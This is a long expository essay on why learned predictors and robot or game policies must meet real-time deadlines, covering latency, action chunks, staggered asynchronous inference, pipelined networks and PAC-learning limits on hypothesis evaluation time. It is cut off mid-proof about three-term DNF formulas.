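# Why learned predictors and policies must be fast to compute, and what speed costs in accuracy

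## Learned functions and the time they take to run

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Examples include a warehouse robot and a program that controls the heating of an office block. Engineers seldom know how to write down the right response to every observation, so they have a computer learn a function from data. A function is a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. A *predictor* is a learned function that takes what the agent has observed and forecasts what it will observe. A *policy* is a learned function that takes the same input and outputs an action.

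An agent applies a learned function repeatedly as it operates, and its surroundings usually keep changing while it computes. A function that takes too long is therefore useless to the agent, however accurate it is. The need for speed rules out some functions and often forces designers to accept a less accurate one. This requirement is separate from the requirements that a good function be easy to find or that it be learnable from a few examples.

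A robot arm that clears cups from a table uses a policy that takes in the latest camera images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup in the basket", and returns a movement. The motors need a new command every 20 milliseconds (ms). A car that has to avoid a pedestrian uses a predictor that takes in the pedestrian's positions over the past two seconds and returns a predicted position for one second from now. If that computation takes 1.2 seconds, the prediction arrives 0.2 seconds after the moment it describes.

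### Training

A learning method needs examples and a set of functions to choose from. In the usual setup for labelled examples (Betke, 2019, *Learning from Examples*), the training set has N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and an unknown function f produced each y from its x. The learner looks for a function that comes close to f. For the pedestrian, x is a recorded track and y is where the person stood a second later, so ordinary recordings supply both. For the arm, x can be what the camera recorded and y the movement a human operator made at that moment. A policy can also learn by trial and error from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning.

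The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions from which the learning method picks. A small class for predicting the pedestrian's next position contains every rule that computes it as a weighted sum of the last few positions, and learning means choosing the weights. A neural network with a fixed layout defines a much larger class. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each setting of these parameters defines a function. The class of all computer programs is larger still.

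*Training* is the process of choosing the function. It can take weeks on thousands of processors without slowing the arm or the car, as long as it finishes before they start work. *Running time* is the computation needed to apply the learned function to one input, which the agent must repeat each time it acts.

### The loop and its clocks

An agent repeats a loop in which its sensors record an observation, its computer applies the function, and its motors carry out the result. How fast the loop must run depends on the system being controlled. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) says that the policy must produce actions at the system's control frequency. The time available for each action may be milliseconds for a physical robot or a website that recommends videos, and minutes for a building's control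 system. The time between one command and the next is called the control period. For the arm, it is 20 ms, which corresponds to a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz).

*Latency* is the time from receiving an observation to producing the answer based on it. *Throughput* is the number of answers produced per second. For a single computer that handles one observation at a time, throughput is the inverse of latency. If ten computers share the arm's camera images and each needs 200 ms per image, together they can produce 50 answers a second, enough for a command every 20 ms, but each answer still arrives 200 ms after its image. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues make the same point about copying an agent onto several machines. To simulate latency, they make the robot respond at each step to the action that the agent chose n steps earlier. To simulate low throughput, they let the agent choose an action only at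 every k-th step and repeat it in between.

Many recent robot policies widen the gap between the two quantities by returning a sequence of future movements, an *action chunk*, for each observation. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take images and a written instruction as input and output movements. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) describes one that steers a medical endoscope. Its mean latency is 70.1 ms, so it processes about 14 new images a second. Dividing that latency among all the actions in a chunk gives an idealised interval of 3.50 ms per action, or about 285 actions a second. This rate is a correct count of actions, but it doesn't measure how soon the endoscope can respond to what the camera sees.

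A test with a real arm shows how throughput behaves when the robot has to wait for its policy. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports one policy running on four combinations of software and hardware, with the arm picking up a cup. The arm carried out 25 actions at 20 Hz, stopped, and waited for the next 25. With S actions per chunk, a round-trip latency L and an interval Δt between actions, the rate of executed actions is roughly

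S / (L + SΔt).

Latency ranged from 111.4 to 3,652.9 ms, a factor of about 33, but the rate fell only from 17.7 to 5.0 actions a second because the arm spends 1.25 seconds of every cycle moving, whatever the latency. A delay does little harm when the object is a stationary cup, but a pedestrian can move during it.

*Action age* is the time from an observation to the moment the action based on it takes effect. Of these times, it matters most to an agent in a changing world, and it includes more than latency. *PhyAI* (2026) divides the path from observation to action into five stages: capturing the observation, moving data between the robot and the computer, queueing, running the policy, and handing the result to the motor controller. Observation and actuation still take time however fast the policy becomes. Published latencies often cover only one stage. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a policy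 that runs at 32 Hz on a single consumer graphics processor. Its timing starts when the observation is already in the processor's memory and ends when the action chunk is ready there, so it excludes input preparation and transfer, communication, and the movement itself. This is a reasonable way to compare policies, but it gives only a lower bound on action age.

Chunks further increase the age of the observation behind an action, because the robot carries out the later actions of a chunk long after the camera took the picture. *vla.simd* (2026) converts a latency T into a delay of d = ⌈fT⌉ control steps, where f is the control frequency and the brackets mean rounding up. Every executed action rests on an observation at least d steps old. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) gives the upper limit. If the robot uses e actions from each chunk before it switches to the next, an action may rest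 on an observation d + e steps old. With a latency of 70 ms and a control period of 20 ms, d is 4. If the arm then uses 10 actions per chunk, its actions rest on observations about 80 to 280 ms old.

*FASTER* (2026) explains that a robot's reaction time depends both on its policy's latency and on how often the policy starts processing a new image. Suppose someone knocks a cup just after the camera has taken the image that the policy is processing. The robot cannot respond to the knock until the policy has started on a newer image and finished processing it.

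A simulator that pauses its world while the policy computes does not show the effects of slow computation. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, therefore keeps separate clocks for the environment and the agent. It advances the scene by the time the policy took to compute before the new actions begin.

### How size becomes seconds

The running time of a neural network follows roughly from its size. The numbers here are round ones, picked for illustration. Take a network with 8 billion parameters that receives its observation as 1,000 tokens, the small pieces into which such networks divide text and images. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The observation then costs

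2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations,

and a processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second gets through them in 80 ms. It can work on all thousand tokens side by side, since all of them are there at the start.

A network of this kind generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the computation consists of *serial steps*, which must run one after another. At every step the processor has to fetch all the parameters from memory again. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes 8 ms if the memory delivers 2 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for a single token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so memory speed determines how long each step takes.

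If each token of the answer requires one such fetch, a one-token answer takes about 88 ms and a 500-token answer about 4.1 seconds. The arm's control period is 20 ms, so the short answer arrives more than four periods after the observation and the long one more than two hundred. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 12 centimetres during the short delay and nearly 6 metres during the long one. Running copies of the network on more processors, or answering many requests together with one fetch of the parameters, would raise throughput but would not change either delay.

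*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports separate timings for the parts of a real robot's policy. On one RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics processor, the policy needs 282.5 ms to turn an observation into a chunk of 30 actions. A single pass over the observation takes 84.8 ms, and refining a draft of the movement in ten serial steps takes another 163.4 ms. At one action every 20 ms, the 30 actions would last 600 ms, so the policy could produce actions faster than the arm used them, but each action would still be based on an image at least 282.5 ms old.

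Parameter count alone does not determine how long a learned function takes to run. The policy in *From Pixels to Actions* took 515.4 ms to run until its developers nearly halved the delay by compiling the code and storing some intermediate results for reuse. These changes moved the predicted positions by at most 0.002 centimetres, so for practical purposes the function stayed the same.

Published latencies for π0, a widely used robot policy, vary at least as much. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists about 100 ms, in a table whose comparison figures come from earlier publications. *EndoVLA-OOV* measured 17.69 inputs a second on a newer processor, or about 57 ms each. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) reduced the latency to below 33 ms on a single RTX 4090, fast enough to process every frame from a 30-frame-a-second camera. The three figures are not directly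 comparable because the set-ups may differ in more than speed, but they are reason to treat any reported latency as specific to the machine and software used.

### Polynomial time and a deadline in milliseconds

Theorists prefer a measure that does not depend on the machine. They usually count a computation as feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time stays below a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. This limits how quickly running time grows with input size, but does not determine how long the computation takes on any particular input. A polynomial-time function can therefore be too slow for an engineer to use, while a function that does not run in polynomial time can be fast enough on the inputs the engineer has.

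Suppose a predictor needs n³ operations for an image of n pixels, which means it runs in polynomial time. An image of a million pixels would require 10¹⁸ operations, and the processor from the earlier example, working at full capacity, would need 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Now suppose a policy tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices, using a thousand operations for each. The number of combinations is 2ⁿ, which outgrows every fixed power of n, so this policy does not run in polynomial time. The same processor would finish in a few millionths of a second with 20 choices, which give about a million combinations, but would need more than two months with 60 choices.

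Polynomial time and running time in milliseconds are useful standards for different purposes. A faster processor can help a function meet a deadline, but it cannot turn exponential growth into polynomial growth. Results about polynomial time therefore identify functions that will be too slow on large inputs even with better hardware. An engineer whose robot arm has a fixed camera and a fixed control period has one input size and one machine, so the running time in milliseconds determines whether a function is fast enough.

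### The textbook statement

Teachers of the subject have long advised choosing a class of functions with an eye to running them later. Russell, Norvig and Davis, in the standard textbook *Artificial intelligence*, give this as one of the reasons for preferring simple hypothesis spaces, their term for hypothesis classes, since whoever learns a function presumably wants to compute it afterwards. A linear function, such as the weighted sum of past positions, is sure to be quick to compute, but an arbitrary program may never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt, so one cannot simply screen out in advance the programs that won't.

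Restricting the class of functions avoids this problem. *Analyze This*, an introductory text on computation from Brown University, notes that less expressive models of computation can make it possible to check whether a computation will halt, or even guarantee that every computation finishes in a relatively short time. The restriction also means that programmers can no longer write every program, and that the function closest to the truth may lie outside the class available to a learner.

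The textbook contrast is extreme, and an agent needs much more than a program that halts. The 8-billion-parameter network always halts if its answer has a fixed maximum length, but it still finishes too late for the arm's next command. A timer can make any program halt by stopping it after 20 ms, but the arm would then often have no movement to carry out.

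## Why a changing world sets a deadline

The demand for speed follows from four premises about an agent and its surroundings:

1. The world changes while the agent computes.
2. An answer loses value as the observation behind it gets older.
3. The agent needs a new answer at every step.
4. Nobody can work out all the answers beforehand and store them.

If all four hold, the environment sets an upper bound on the running time of a learned function. A *real-time environment* is one that keeps changing while the agent computes, such as a street or a kitchen, but not a chessboard.

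Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose value. They trained two reinforcement learning methods on four simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different bodies walk. They delayed either the observations or the actions by up to 20 time steps. The total reward per episode fell as the delay grew, by similar amounts in both cases. When they delayed only the reward signal, performance didn't drop much until the delay reached about 100 steps. So the agents coped fairly well with late feedback on their actions, but badly with acting on old observations. *Staleness error* is the error that arises because the world has changed since the observation.

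Slow computation is only one cause of delay. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that only the total of the delays in observing, computing and acting matters for the decision. A slow camera therefore leaves the policy less time to compute.

A policy must give an answer at every step because the machinery it controls needs regular commands. The robot arm's motors need one every 20 ms. If the policy has none ready, the machine falls back on a *default behaviour*, such as standing still or repeating the last action. This may be harmless for an arm above an empty table, but a car driving towards a pedestrian will keep going if it repeats its last action.

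A table of stored answers needs no computation beyond finding the right entry, but a complete table is practical only when the possible inputs are few. A controller that reads four sensors with 100 levels each has 10⁸ possible inputs, and one-byte answers to all of them fit in 100 megabytes. But even if every pixel of an 84-by-84 image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶, or about 10²¹²⁴, different images, which is far too many to store. Most of them will never occur, but nobody can list in advance those that will. An incomplete table could return the answer for the most similar stored image, but finding that image takes time. The deadline still applies when a complete table fits in memory, and the table meets it because it is a very fast function.

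### Simulators that wait

Most reinforcement learning research omits the deadline. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each state and action. In this model, the environment stays in state s until the agent chooses a, however long that takes.

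Simulators also typically pause their clock between the observation and the action, as *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a research robot, explains.

An agent trained as if deliberation were instantaneous can learn habits that fail when deliberation takes real time. In an experiment in *Engagement Process* (2026), agents chose among five modes of deliberation before acting, and the more accurate modes were slower. An agent trained with instantaneous deliberation picked the slowest mode in over 93% of episodes. When deliberation took real time, it missed the deadline in 79.0% of episodes and ended with a negative total reward. A second agent, trained with deliberation taking real time, used the slowest mode 21.2% of the time and never missed a deadline. The task is a toy, but the first agent failed because its training gave it no reason to save time.

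Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, removed the pause. In their formulation the agent has exactly one time step to select an action. During step t the environment carries out the action aₜ, which the agent chose earlier, and moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Over the same interval the agent computes its next action, aₜ₊₁, from what it knew when the step began. The probability of the next pair of state and action is

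p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where π is the policy. The two factors multiply because neither side waits for the other. In the turn-based scheme the policy needs only the state. Here it also needs the action in progress, which helps to determine where the world will be when the next one takes over. If the arm is already swinging left, the right next command differs from the one for an arm at rest.

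Mathematically, this is the turn-based scheme with a one-step delay, so existing methods still run, but less well. Ramstedt and Pal tested soft actor-critic, a standard method for learning continuous movements, on simulated walking and similar tasks, and it performed worse in the real-time versions. They traced the loss partly to the method, which had to learn from data that actions take effect one step late, though the designer already knows this. A variant with the delay built in learned much faster under the same constraint. In four of six tasks it also beat the original method running without a time constraint, though Ramstedt and Pal attribute that to a change in the network's design. Some of the performance loss from delay in experiments is therefore avoidable, and results such as those of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues may overstate how much is unavoidable.

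In turn-based tasks, the world does not change while the agent computes. Ramstedt and Pal show that their formulation includes these tasks as a special case, in which the state records whose turn it is and the world changes only on its own turns. The argument sets no deadline for such tasks, so a program that solves chess problems for a magazine, for example, can take all week.

Many turn-based tasks still have a time limit. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Speed Hex and Speed Go, versions of two board games in which the board stays fixed between moves while the player's remaining time runs down. The limit applies to the whole game, so the agent can choose how to divide its time among the moves. Benchmarks have also begun to distinguish between ways of handling time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) can run its tasks on a paused clock, in real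 time, or on a clock that advances with the number of tokens the model generates.

### Learning, inaction and delay

In a simulator, a time step need not correspond to any real duration, but a robot's motors or a game's screen fix its length, and a large network may need many steps to compute one answer. *RT-HCP* (2025) deals with robots that have this problem. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues worked out what such an agent loses in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024).

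Riemer and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward an agent misses compared with an ideal policy that acts at every step without delay. Suppose a game shows a new frame every F seconds, the agent's policy has latency L, the agent acts once every I seconds, and play lasts T seconds. They prove that total regret is the sum of three parts, and they give the size of each in the worst environment, ignoring constant factors.

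**Learning** adds regret at least on the order of √(T/I), where T/I is the number of decisions the agent makes. Some of those decisions are bad because the agent is still finding out what works. This regret also arises in turn-based tasks. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the regret per decision shrinks towards zero. The formula gives 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision.

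**Inaction** costs on the order of

(T/I) × (I − F)/F.

The agent follows its default behaviour for (I − F)/F frames per decision. Over time T, this adds up to T/F − T/I, the total number of frames minus the number of decisions. In the worst environment the default behaviour gets no reward, so each of those frames is a loss. The loss per second stays the same however long the agent learns.

**Delay** costs at least on the order of

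(T/I) × (1 − p^⌈L/F⌉).

The exponent is the number of frames that pass while the policy computes, rounded up. The number p measures how predictable the environment is in its least predictable situation. Each state and action has a most likely next state, and p is the lowest probability among these next states. If the environment is deterministic, p is 1 and delay does not reduce performance.

Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and the policy needs 200 ms per decision. A *sequential* agent, which finishes one decision before it starts the next, acts on only 5 frames a second, and the default behaviour covers the other 55. More training doesn't help, because even a perfect policy would have the same limit.

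Riemer and colleagues propose running several copies of the policy with staggered starts. Twelve processes, each starting one frame after the previous one, produce an action for every frame, which eliminates the inaction. If all twelve started together, they would also finish together and overwrite one another's actions. Even with staggering, each action is based on an observation 12 frames old. If p is 0.99, the delay factor is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

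The proof uses an imaginary environment with many states arranged in a ring. In each state a different action earns one point, and the default behaviour earns none. At every frame the environment stays in the same state with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves to the next one. Twelve frames after an observation, it is still in the same state with probability 0.886, so there is about an 11% chance that it has moved on. An agent with no latency would earn 60 points a second. The twelve staggered processes earn about 53, and the sequential agent earns about 4.4.

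One can also turn the formula round and ask how slow a policy may be. If an agent can afford to lose a share ε of its reward to delay, its latency must satisfy roughly

L ≤ F × ln(1 − ε) / ln p.

With ε = 5% and p = 0.99, this allows 5 whole frames, or 83 ms. With p = 0.999 it allows 51 frames, or 850 ms. With p = 0.9 it allows less than one frame, so a policy that takes even one frame is too slow. The environment determines everything on the right-hand side except the loss one is prepared to accept.

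The formula is too strict for a real task because it counts every change in the world. Riemer and colleagues give a tighter version that counts only changes that alter the best action. For example, clouds moving behind the pedestrian change the car's camera image at every frame but don't change what the car should do.

Latency also varies from one decision to the next, and Riemer and colleagues give two ways for the staggering to allow for this. In the first, every process waits to act until the longest computation time seen so far has passed. The actions then come at even intervals, which makes learning easier, but there must be enough processes to cover the slowest case. The second method spaces the processes by the average computation time and gradually stops the waiting, which requires fewer processes but makes the actions less regular. The experiments on game performance used even spacing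 because computation times varied little.

### What the game experiments found

Riemer and colleagues tested their method on games at roughly 60 frames a second, with "press no button" as the default behaviour. The agents learned by DQN, which trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The networks had 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion parameters, and each process ran on its own processor core.

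In Pokémon Blue, the agents faced 295 battles and, in a separate test, 93 wild creatures to catch. They had to win each encounter before moving on to the next. The game waits for input, so a slow agent only takes longer. A sequential agent acted every 5 frames with the smallest of the three networks, every 8 with the next and every 70 with the largest, which had 100 million parameters. Staggered agents progressed faster, most clearly with the largest network. This fits the game's delay of up to 17 frames in responding to a button, since acting more often than that gains little. Progress per button press didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of agent, which suggests that the staggered agents progressed faster because they pressed more buttons in the same time.

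In Tetris, pieces fall whether or not the agent moves them, and a badly placed piece stays in the way. Each agent started from one recorded episode of human play and then learned over 2,000 episodes. Sequential agents with 1 million or more parameters did no better than random play. Staggered agents earned much more reward than sequential ones, even with the delay of the billion-parameter network.

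An agent needs its policy less often if its default action is good enough. Doing nothing is safe in Pokémon but loses the game in Tetris. Riemer and colleagues suggest that designers could improve the default where it is dangerous, and observe that the default then becomes another model with a shorter running time. The agent still faces a deadline at every step, which this simpler model meets.

In three Atari games, the effect of delay depended on how predictable the game was. In Boxing, the opponent moves quite randomly, and a delay of only 3 frames made human-level play very difficult. In Krull, events are predictable enough for agents to surpass human scores even with a considerable delay. When Riemer and colleagues doubled the number of layers without changing the number of parameters, computation took longer and the gap between staggered and sequential agents widened.

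In the Tetris and Atari experiments, Riemer and colleagues measured how long each large network takes, then trained a small network under that delay to keep differences in learning speed out of the comparison. The delay for the billion-parameter network was about 600 frames, or 10 seconds. The results show how much delay an agent can tolerate in these games, but not that a larger network plays better, which would be the reason to accept the delay. Play in Pokémon and Tetris also stayed well below human level, and the researchers expect more intricate play to tolerate less delay.

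The method also needs many processes to act on every frame. Their number grows roughly in proportion to the computation time, so a delay of 600 frames requires about 600 processes. This was manageable because the processes ran on separate processor cores. On a single graphics processor they would compete for memory, a problem Riemer and colleagues leave open.

### Layers that work in parallel

Adding processors therefore solves the problem of inaction but does not reduce delay, and the same is true of action chunks. Reducing delay requires shortening the chain of serial steps between an observation and the action it leads to.

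Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, run a network's layers in parallel so that it produces answers more often. Layers normally work one after another, so each is idle while the others work. In a *pipeline*, each layer starts on the next observation as soon as it finishes with the current one. If each of N layers takes time δ, the network produces an answer every δ instead of every Nδ. Each observation still has to pass through all N layers, so the resulting action comes Nδ after the observation.

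Anokin and colleagues add shortcuts, which they call temporal skip connections. The newest observation reaches the output through a single layer, while older ones have passed through two, three or more. The final action combines rough processing of the newest observation with more thorough processing of slightly older ones. In the bound on regret from delay, the exponent falls from Nδ to δ, with time counted in frames. For three layers of 4 frames each and p = 0.99, the delay factor drops from 11% to about 4%. The network also receives its own recent actions as input because, as Ramstedt and Pal explained, it otherwise has no information about which actions are still taking effect.

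The drawback is that fresh information gets only shallow processing. On four simulated movement tasks, with layers that took from 1 to 4 time steps, the agents with shortcuts usually matched or beat those without. In Hopper, a one-legged jumper, they matched an agent with no delay at every layer speed, but in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, they fell well short. To test whether training caused the shortfall, Anokin and colleagues took a fast-running HalfCheetah policy that scored about 11,000 and trained the parallel network to copy it. The copy scored 7,590, about the same as the 7,892 that the network reached by learning directly. So the network could not express the better policy within its time limit, even when trained to imitate it. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the best version reached only about half the score of an agent without delay.

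The speedup depended on the hardware. On a graphics processor, a 100-layer network ran 350% faster in parallel. On an ordinary 32-core processor, the gain was 6% with ten layers and at most 1% with more than twenty, because the threads lost time waiting for one another. The learning experiments used at most five layers, so they do not show how well the shortcuts would work in networks as large as those robots now use.

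### Predicting ahead

If an answer will arrive 200 ms late, the agent can try to compute the right action for 200 ms from now. Footballers do this when they run to where the ball will land. In a deterministic world, this would fully compensate for the delay, which is why the delay term vanishes when p is 1.

In an uncertain world, prediction recovers part of the loss. In the earlier ring of states, with the billion-parameter network's delay of 599 frames, an agent that assumes the world hasn't moved is right with probability 0.99⁵⁹⁹, or 0.2%. An agent that knows the odds will expect about 6 moves, and if it bets on exactly 6, it is right about 16% of the time. No calculation from the old observation can do better, because that observation contains no information about which moves happened afterwards.

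A separate predictor adds its own delay. If the rest of the loop takes 200 ms and the predictor takes 50 ms, the action arrives after 250 ms, so a forecast of the world 200 ms ahead falls 50 ms short. A designer can lengthen the forecast to cover the extra time, but a longer forecast is harder to get right. Training the slow policy itself to choose actions for the future avoids the extra computation but leaves the same uncertainty. When latency varies, it is also hard to know how far ahead to forecast. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that congestion in a network or a processor makes one long delay more likely to follow another, so the agent can't rely on the average delay.

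Muppidi and colleagues' agents play real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake using a search over future moves that can take several frames. While the search runs, a fast policy that needs about 2 ms chooses an action for every frame. The search simulates these same actions to predict the state the game will be in when it finishes, and plans from there. The slow search is useful only because the fast policy controls the game in the meantime and makes the agent's own behaviour predictable.

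### Deadlines in microseconds

In some physical systems, the time limit is so short that it determines what kind of function can be used. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the plasma drifts off unless a controller keeps correcting the currents in the coils. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. It takes in 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, which leaves 100 microseconds (µs) per decision, so they kept the policy network small. The network that evaluated the policy's actions during training could be larger because it never had to run on the machine. The 8-billion-parameter network from the earlier example takes 80 ms just to take in an observation, which is 800 times as long as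 the tokamak policy has for each decision.

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and the detectors produce far more data than anyone can store. *The CMS trigger system* (CMS Collaboration, 2017) describes how one of the detectors selects what to keep. A first filter, built in hardware, passes on at most 100,000 crossings a second and has about 4 microseconds (µs) to decide on each. It has to meet this deadline because the detector's electronics can hold the full record of a crossing for only those 4 µs, after which it is lost. A new crossing arrives every 25 nanoseconds (ns), so the filter works as a pipeline, with about 160 crossings in progress at any moment. Its throughput is one decision every 25 ns, and its latency is about 4 µs.

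The 4 µs must also cover moving signals to and from the detector, so a learned function gets only part of that time. Duarte, Han and colleagues (2018) fitted a small neural network into it by laying the network out on a programmable chip, as described in *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics*. The network uses 16 input numbers to sort sprays of particles by their origin. It has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 units, and its latency is on the order of 100 ns.

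## Fast to run, fast to learn, and learnable from few examples

The deadline applied only to the running time of the collider's network, so its designers could train it for as long as they liked. A limit on running time constrains the learned function itself. The learning method should also finish training in a reasonable time and not need too many examples. "Efficient learning" can mean meeting any of these three requirements, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others.

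### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework for keeping them apart goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. In its usual form, each input x is a string of n bits, such as the answers to n yes-or-no questions about an object. An unknown function f, the target, gives each input a label, 0 or 1. The learner knows only that f belongs to some class C, for instance the class of all rules like "metal and not red". The inputs come independently from a probability distribution D, which the learner doesn't know either. After seeing m labelled examples, the learner outputs a function h, its hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution:

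error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A method achieves *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning of C if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε. This must hold for every target f in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. The definition allows an error of ε because the examples may never include some rare inputs, and a failure probability of δ because the whole sample may be unrepresentative. The number of examples must stay below a polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the target's description. The method is *efficient* if its training time also stays below such a polynomial.

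A short argument, which Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out, shows how many examples are enough. Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and the learner picks any function in it that fits all m examples. A function with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. That is at most δ if

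m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

If a rule joins yes-or-no features with "and", each feature can appear, appear negated, or be absent, so 20 features give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 532 examples are enough.

There is a quick method for finding a rule of this kind that fits the examples, though the formula doesn't provide it. The method starts with the rule that requires all 20 features and all 20 negations at once, which no object satisfies. It then goes through the examples labelled 1 and removes every requirement that one of them violates. After one such example, the remaining rule takes at most 20 checks to apply, so this class is fast to run, fast to learn, and learnable from few examples.

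### Why the theory limits running time

If the definition did not limit how long a hypothesis may take to run, a learner could output a program that stores all the examples and, for each new input, searches C for a function that fits them and applies it to that input. Training would take no longer than copying the data, and the sample-size formula would guarantee accurate answers, but each prediction would require a search that might take years. Every class learnable from few examples would count as efficiently learnable, so the word "efficiently" would add no further requirement.

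The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Probably Approximately Correct Learning* therefore require the hypothesis class to be *polynomially evaluatable*, meaning that some algorithm must compute h(x) in time polynomial in n and in the length of h's description. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) counts a learning method as running in time t only if each hypothesis it produces also takes at most t to evaluate on any input.

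Both versions allow far more computing time than a control period does. Under Servedio's rule, a method that trains for a week may output a function that takes a week to make each prediction.

*Nearest-neighbour prediction*, which engineers commonly use, puts off its work in this way. It is the incomplete table described earlier. Training stores the examples, and the program answers with the label of the most similar one. A million examples of 1,000 numbers each, at four bytes a number, fill 4 gigabytes. The memory in the earlier examples could deliver that in 2 ms, which is fast enough for the robot arm. With 100 million examples, the same search would take 200 ms, or ten control periods. Adding data makes the predictor more accurate but slower. It still counts as polynomially evaluatable, because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of its description, which includes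 the stored data. An index can narrow the search, but building one happens before use and so counts as training.

### Fast to run, infeasible to learn

Some functions are quick to compute and have short descriptions, but no fast algorithm can learn them. The clearest examples are *pseudorandom functions*, which come from cryptography. A family of them has one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key no fast algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips.

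Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a family from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. With a generator that turns 128 bits into 256, for example, the function starts with a 128-bit key and reads the input x one bit at a time. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. After the last bit, it outputs the first bit of the remaining string. A 64-bit input takes 64 uses of the generator.

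There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. By the sample-size formula, with ε = 5% and δ = 1% as before, 1,867 examples are enough that, almost certainly, every key that fits them all gives a function that is at least 95% right. But a computer that tested 2 × 10¹⁴ keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years to try them all.

A cleverer method than trying every key can't exist either, if the generator is sound. As Aaronson explains, a learner that could predict the function on new inputs would thereby distinguish it from a truly random function, whose values on new inputs nobody can predict. That contradicts the assumption that the family is pseudorandom. The argument holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, as long as the hypothesis is fast to run. A slow hypothesis could simply contain the search through all the keys, so the limit on running time is what gives the result its force. (The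 same generators also produce sequences that no fast predictor can forecast.)

Kearns and Valiant showed that some classes of functions much more ordinary than those designed to keep secrets are also fast to run but hard to learn. One example is *finite automata*, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and look up in a fixed table which state to enter next. They run very fast, since each symbol takes one look-up. Yet a polynomial-time method that could learn them from random examples of accepted and rejected strings would also break RSA, a widely used cryptosystem. Statistical models of bounded treewidth are likewise fast to use but hard to find.

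All of these results depend on unproved assumptions, and Servedio explains why they must. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, which few experts believe, then for any reasonable class of fast functions, some polynomial-time algorithm would find one that fits the data. An unconditional proof that finding such a function is hard would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

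### A form that is easier to find and slower to run

Changing the form of the hypothesis doesn't make pseudorandom functions easier to learn. It can make other functions much easier to learn, but the agent then has to do more computation every time it uses the learned function.

A *literal* is a feature or its negation, and a *term* joins literals with "and". A *three-term DNF* (disjunctive normal form) formula joins three terms with "or", as in "(metal and red) or (wooden and not heavy) or (small and round)". Pitt and Valiant showed that these formulas are hard to learn if the learner must also output a three-term DNF formula, which is called *proper* learning.

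The proof in the University of Oxford notes turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. In the puzzle, some points are joined by lines, and each point must be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A fast method for this puzzle would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The learning problem has one feature for each point. Each point i gives an example labelled 1, in which every feature is 1 except feature i. Each line between i and j gives an example labelled 0, in which every feature is 1 except features i and j.

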